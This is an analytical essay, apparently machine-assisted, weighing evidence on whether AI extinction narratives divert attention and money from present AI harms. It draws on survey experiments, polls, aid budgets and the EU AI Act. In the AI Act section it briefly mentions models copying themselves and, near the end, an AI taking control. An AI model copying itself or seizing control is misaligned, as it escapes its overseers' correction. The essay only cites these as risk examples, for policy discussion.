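*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024, that tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

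Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. "Significant" means statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

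| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | Not measured | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

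People who read the headlines thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most ratings of immediate harms rose slightly or stayed about the same. In Study 3, participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and thought AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact.

The exception is the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which only just missed significance after the correction. On its own, this would be some evidence of distraction, but Study 3 was larger and found a small rise. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely to be the general pattern. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale.

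This is good evidence against the idea that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is much weaker evidence about how newspapers and parliaments divide their attention. A participant can rate every risk ten out of ten, but a parliament can't spend the same week on two bills. Participants also read the extinction headlines on top of their normal reading, whereas an editor may have to drop a story about biased software to make room for one about extinction. Finally, participants read only five headlines in one sitting, so the results can't show what years of exposure would do.

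These results also don't show whether concern about extinction draws attention away from poverty or disease. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how important other societal issues were, but the main text of their article reports only the ratings of AI. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". His advice is reasonable, but the experiments don't show that governments and funders can follow it.

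### Where the public ranks AI

In the United States, AI ranks well below the economy when pollsters ask about public problems in general. It should rank high if concern about extinction were displacing concern about poverty. In *Most Important Problem*, Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without offering a list. In the survey that began on 1 September 2026, shortly before the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI, 31% named an economic problem, down from 38% in August.

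Polls before the November midterm elections had similar results. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. An AP-NORC survey, also reported by EconoTimes, put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

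The evidence from outside the United States is older. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of 107 countries from March to October 2025, which also let people answer in their own words. The economy was the most common answer, given by a median of 23% of respondents across countries.

AI regulation can have wide support even if voters give it low priority. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in September that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI, but those people could still choose a candidate because of rent or medical bills.

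*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the danger connects to their lives. In tests with 1,063 people, messages about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, worked better. If extinction messages move so few people, they can't be taking much public energy away from other problems. But a campaign that relies on them may miss a chance to win support for rules on AI's present harms.

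### Worry and attention

Psychologists use the phrase "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people who start worrying about one threat worry less about others. In 2023 Matthew Sisco and colleagues tested this idea using the COVID-19 pandemic and climate change. People who became more worried about the pandemic did not become less worried about the climate, but public attention to the climate fell as attention to the pandemic rose.

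If the same is true of AI, Hoes and Gilardi could be right that concern about present harms survives, even if the critics are right that coverage of those harms shrinks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, takes a similar position. It treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Their argument concerns officials and experts, and surveys of the general public include few of them.

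Even so, the pandemic is an extreme comparison, because it closed schools, filled hospitals and received far more news coverage than AI extinction has.

### How the budgets compare

Spending is easier to compare than attention. 80,000 Hours estimates that 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $200 million a year. Rich countries gave about $210 billion in official aid in 2024, according to the OECD, and aid fell by more than 20% in 2025.

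| Yearly spending | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| AI alignment and control | $0.2 billion |
| GiveWell's grants, 2025 | $0.4 billion |
| Fall in official aid, 2025 | More than $40 billion |
| Official aid after the fall | Less than $170 billion |

AI safety work therefore costs about 0.1% as much as official aid. The fall in aid was more than 200 times the whole AI safety budget, so money moving from aid to AI safety cannot explain it. The estimate of AI safety spending leaves out people who work on AI policy, but even five times that estimate would be under 1% of aid.

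Extinction risk and present problems are more likely to compete for money among the few donors who consider both. AI safety funding is similar in size to GiveWell's grants, and some of the same people fund both. These donors could plausibly move money from malaria prevention to AI safety, although Coefficient Giving greatly increased its support for GiveWell in 2026, when public concern about extinction was unusually high.

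Spending figures also don't measure political time. A minister's week or a committee hearing adds almost nothing to a budget, but it may be what a neglected problem needs most. To test whether concern about AI extinction takes this time away from present problems, researchers would have to follow hearings, bills and the work of regulators over several years, and estimate what would have filled the time otherwise.

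### Can the same rules serve both aims?

One reply to the critics is that the two sides often want the same laws. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued in 2023 that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. The Stochastic Parrots statement supports their argument to some extent, because it includes measures that someone worried about extinction could also support. Gebru and colleagues agreed with the pause letter's call for systems to trace and watermark synthetic media. They also wanted companies to document their training data and models and to be accountable for what their products do.

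The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains rules on both kinds of harm. Companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The preamble's examples of these risks range from models copying themselves to harmful bias and disinformation. The same testers and regulators can therefore work on both extinction risk and present harms, using the same incident reports.

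But most of the Act's protection against everyday harms comes from separate rules for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and welfare. Developers of these systems must check their data for bias and make human oversight possible. Testing whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon does not reveal whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women, so each kind of test needs its own experts and standards. Lawmakers can also change one set of rules without changing the other. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for hiring, credit and similar uses, but not the duties on the most powerful models. A main reason it gave was that technical standards were late, which has little to do with extinction.

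The Act does less to address liability. It gives people harmed by AI no general right to compensation, and in February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw a separate proposal to make compensation claims easier. The reply to the critics is therefore right about testing and incident reports, but a government that wants to stop biased hiring or compensate victims also has to pass and enforce other rules.

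Preventing extinction and solving older social problems overlap in public health. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, considers the fear that AI will help somebody design a virus that kills everyone. The direct danger is the virus, and AI only makes it cheaper or quicker to produce. Benthall finds it strange that the warnings cause alarm about AI but not about underinvestment in epidemiology. He argues that anyone serious about the danger should urgently want stronger global public health institutions, and liability rules that discourage people from making such viruses with or without AI.

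A laboratory network that detects new pathogens, in case an AI uses one to attack people, would also help a poor country during an ordinary outbreak, so concern about extinction could bring money to that country's health system. The network would not protect people from an AI that took control by other means, a danger that Benthall treats separately. Cash transfers and school meals have no comparable role in preventing extinction and would still have to compete for funding on their own merits.
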